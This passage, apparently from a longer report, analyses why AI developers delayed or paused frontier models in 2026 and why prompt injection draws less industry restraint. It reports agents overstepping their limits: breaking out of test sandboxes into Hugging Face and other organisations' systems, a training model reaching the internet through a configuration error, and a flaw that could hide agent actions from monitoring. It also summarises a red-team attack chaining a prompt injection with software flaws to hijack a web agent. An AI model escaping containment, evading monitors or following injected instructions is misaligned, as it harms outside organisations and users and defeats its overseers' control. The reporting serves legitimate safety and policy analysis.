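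By thezvi's reading, Anthropic's prospectus tells investors that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to improve AI. A company that believes this will feel pressure from competitors in almost every decision, including those it would have made anyway. Anthropic's ambition would probably have led it to the same technology eventually, but competitors give it a reason to get there sooner. Its own policy shows that they also gave it a reason not to promise to stop.

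## Why have developers sometimes held back despite competition?

AI developers delayed or withheld frontier models at least six times in 2026, though none of these decisions was about prompt injection. Half followed incidents in which a developer's own models had got into systems they were not supposed to reach. Fear of regulation and pressure from staff probably also played a part, but there is little sign that customers asked for any of the delays.

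| Developer | What it held back | When | Trigger or stated reason | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | February to June | Skill at exploiting software flaws | About four months |
| OpenAI | Some training of its newest models | August | A break-in by its agents, and GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | August | Probably break-ins by its models during tests | Several weeks |
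| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September | A model in training reached the internet | 11 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Release shelved |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | November | Security of the weights, and alignment | At least six weeks |

### Models kept from the public

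Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but kept it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Amodei later wrote that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". In a post on X, he dated the hold from February to June and estimated that Anthropic had lost much of a several-month lead as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Despite the restriction, an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day it was announced. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in July, so Anthropic may have used the delay to build better safeguards against misuse.

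Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had overstepped its authority in internal tests. OpenAI may not have lost much time, because about a month later thezvi was already waiting for a version 6.2.

In a smaller case from February 2025, Anthropic briefly delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet for more safety testing. Shortly before launch, its safety team warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were hurrying out their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg, reports that he ordered more tests anyway, a decision he called painful. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, and Anthropic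 released it. Anthropic's pledge to pause was still in force, so the safety team could appeal to a rule the company had already accepted.

### Pauses in training

In July, OpenAI agents that were meant to stay inside a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A month later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the attack and because of preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the company's Critical level of hacking ability. Axios reported that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and OpenAI later wrote that it had kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that the company shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI still launched Astra in early September.

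Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had stopped outside hacking tests of its models and had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, blamed the break-ins partly on poor filtering of broken training environments, which would explain why the company paused the environments.

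OpenAI paused training and internal use in September after a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. It resumed both on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access.

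OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes these repairs, but outsiders have confirmed only part of the company's account. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had reported several weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

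### What a six-week delay costs

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident caused the delay and that Amodei will extend it if he is not satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 others are to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

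Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading US developers are close together. If Anthropic led by three months, a six-week delay would give up nearly half of that lead. Anthropic's income also depends heavily on new models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter. Anthropic can keep selling its current models during the delay, so any loss of sales would come later, when the next model is late.

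A delay would also mean paying for unused computing power. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI alone about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity it ordered is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). But it can use the machines to serve customers or run smaller experiments. It also has about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it can afford some waste and can delay more easily than a start-up with a few months' money left.

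The delay is modest compared with the pace of progress. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the old speed. A company working at double its old speed could stop for six weeks and still make about 77% more progress in a year than it used to (2 × 46/52 ≈ 1.77).

### Incidents, regulation and staff

A developer whose agents have just attacked another company has reason to stop, because a second attack would look like negligence. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them could criticise it or bring a claim against it. This motive explains the timing of OpenAI's August and September pauses better than any other.

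An incident can also hurt developers who had nothing to do with it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious failure of any company's frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Rivals therefore share an interest in preventing disasters, though no company can fully control the risk by being careful itself.

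Developers may also be preparing for rules they expect. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build more capable ones, and Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. A company that expects such a law loses less by adapting early and can point to its own practice when lawmakers write the details. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also argues that companies that obey new safety laws should still face lawsuits over harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

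Companies have a reason to hold back because staff can leave those they consider reckless and join more careful ones. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. thezvi likes the mechanism but suspects some candidates name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. No published figures show how often competitors changed their behaviour as a result.

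Resignations may have had more influence. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning about the race, and within days Amodei published his first essay on slowing down. Infobae reads the essay as repeating Coxon's diagnosis without naming him. The timing is consistent with Coxon having influenced Amodei, but Amodei writes that the speed of progress and the Hugging Face attack persuaded him, and the essay is 3,800 words long, so he may have started it before Coxon left.

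### What customers reward

Amodei has long presented safety as good business. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that he told Fortune in 2025 that companies want models they can easily control and understand. If he is right, Anthropic's strong results on prompt injection should help it sell its models.

Anthropic is more cautious in its prospectus. It tells investors that failing to manage safety could damage its brand and business, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also warns that safety work could make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals, Yeni Şafak reports. These warnings are routine and do not show which effect Anthropic expects to be larger. thezvi thinks the prospectus downplays both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton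 School, told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

Sales in the third quarter of 2026 are little evidence that buyers reward injection resistance. Anthropic had just released Opus 5, which had by far the lowest attack success rate in its comparison with OpenAI's models, yet the company's quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 45%. thezvi attributes the weak quarter to data retention problems, strong competition from Astra, and customers' dislike of several Claude models, including Opus 5. Anthropic's lead in injection protection evidently did not outweigh these problems, although growth might have been even slower without it.

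Data from Vercel, a platform for software developers, are also ambiguous. Open models processed more than half of its text traffic in August, up from 13% in April. Many developers therefore accepted cheaper models, which usually resist injection less well. But Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money spent on the platform, so other customers were willing to pay far more for Claude. They may value its protection or simply find that it writes better code. To separate these motives, someone would have to study how buyers choose between models with similar ability and price but different attack success rates.

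### Did rivals move together?

In September, Amodei's only promise that did not depend on other companies was to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. He wanted developers to coordinate the actual slowdown, and the US government to waive antitrust rules so that they could. thezvi reads Anthropic's October prospectus as telling investors that the company would not slow down alone. In the same prospectus, however, Anthropic disclosed that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. Amodei later presented that delay as part of slowing the frontier. Anthropic apparently thinks it can delay by weeks on its own, but wants rivals to join it in anything longer.

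Other developers have mostly supported restraint only in words. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, but their statement set no threshold or timetable. They proposed measuring a model's ability by perplexity, a score for how well the model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that developers calculate perplexity differently, so scores are hard to compare. Google had meanwhile released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told developers to police themselves without forming a cartel.

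Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that this kind of restraint is fragile because rivals hold back only if they can quickly see that others have done so. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. Outsiders won't see training begin either. Embedded evaluators could confirm such things, and OpenAI has also promised to admit them. But thezvi reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them the full access of an employee, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property. When METR studied Anthropic's speed of progress, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

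### What the sceptics say about the pauses

A sceptic could argue that developers hold back only after a public failure. That fits OpenAI's August pause well. It fits the September pause less well, because OpenAI itself discovered the escape that led to it, and it doesn't fit Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview.

A related complaint is that the companies kept working internally, though OpenAI's September pause did cover internal use of its most capable models. Anthropic's delay is narrower, and Amodei acknowledges that smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, during the delay. Withholding a model from customers can even help its developer, which may keep using it to build the next one while competitors have no access. Anthropic's 14-day wait addresses this, but Tech Trenches objects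 that the company decides which work counts as exempt safety research and has named nobody to check those decisions.

One critic quoted by Freedom Bunker suggests that Anthropic missed its schedule and then presented the delay as restraint. The prospectus is some evidence against this, because Anthropic gave a security reason there a month before the essay, and a false statement to investors could have legal consequences. Technical problems may still have contributed.

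Tech Trenches also notes that the essay appeared 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut, and that such warnings often coincide with launches or fundraising. It concedes that it cannot prove anyone planned the timing. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, so the delay did not visibly alarm investors. But index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not show that holding back benefits a developer financially.

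### Do safety rules protect the leaders?

The most serious suspicion is that Anthropic and OpenAI are asking for laws that would favour established companies over their competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of seeking such laws, a practice known as regulatory capture. The charge has become more plausible as open-weight models have improved. By one estimate, they trail closed models by about four months, and Moonshot sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

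In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy at King's College London, calls the timing of the proposals suspicious. She thinks the companies have real safety concerns and also worry about their business. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, accepts that many of their views are sincere but warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

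Defenders reply that the fears came before the commercial threat. Albergotti (2025), drawing on long experience of corporate claims, judges in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Anthropic's leaders aren't faking these fears. UA.News reports that the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are wary of the industry.

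The effects of Amodei's proposed rules matter more than the motives behind them. The rules would help large AI companies in some ways and their smaller competitors in others. Testing and audits cost roughly the same for a large company as for a small one. If they cost $50 million a year (an invented figure), that would be about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue over the past year but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. However, the rules would apply only at or near the frontier, so a start-up would be exempt until it came close. The 60-to-90-day wait would slow the leaders and help exempt competitors catch up. It would not apply to Chinese developers, but Amodei also supports three bills that he hopes would restrain them, and those could protect US companies from their cheapest competition.

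Anthropic's lobbying gave critics a better argument when a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress leaked in October. The bill would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside testing and incident reporting, and Tech Trenches reports that only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model. It would have done more to protect all developers from regulation than to protect leading developers from newcomers. After criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the bill, and by 30 November Amodei was arguing that states should be free to go further than federal law.

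### Why injection gets less attention

Prompt injection creates few of the pressures that led to these pauses. A hijacked agent that forwards one customer's email harms that customer and perhaps the vendor's reputation. It won't make Congress regulate the whole industry, so rivals have little reason to promise each other anything. The customer may never notice, whereas Hugging Face discovered the break-in and made it public.

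The nearest equivalent to these pauses came in 2025, when Anthropic limited its browser extension to 1,000 users while it improved the protections. That decision covered a single product, and no developer is known to have promised to hold back an agent if attacks on it succeed above a certain rate. Vendors also can't apply the strictest measure in OpenAI's overhaul, cutting off internet access for models in training, to browser agents, because those need the internet to work.

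Monitoring an agent's actions and limiting what it can access reduce harm whether the agent misbehaves on its own or an attacker redirects it through prompt injection. But the release hold that Anthropic announced in November depends on better misuse classifiers, which do little against injections.

### What shared red-teaming changes

Joint testing has improved individual products. In July 2025, experts from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation attacked ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's general-purpose web agent. They found two conventional security flaws that at first looked useless because other protections blocked them. When they combined the flaws with a prompt injection, they got past those protections about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user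 on websites where the user was logged in. Testing the model alone would not have revealed this attack, because it depended on flaws in the software around the model.

Public contests such as the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena also put pressure on vendors. The organisers can rank models even when their developers publish nothing about injection, so buyers can compare them and a developer with a bad result has a reason to improve. OpenAI and Anthropic now both report results on Arena attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* from Reflection, a newcomer, lists a public injection bounty run by Gray Swan among the checks on the company's first model. These are signs that a common test is becoming normal, though attack success rates might have fallen without it.

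Such contests are also cheap. The Arena's prizes came to about $3,000 per model before staff and computing costs, far less than the cost of delaying a frontier model by six weeks. But a bad result has no automatic consequence, and the contests mostly test models without the products built around them. The mandatory testing that Amodei wants could attach a consequence to bad results, because regulators could block a release. But the priorities he lists for it are biological and cyber threats, loss of control and national security, which probably don't cover an agent that leaks its user's email.
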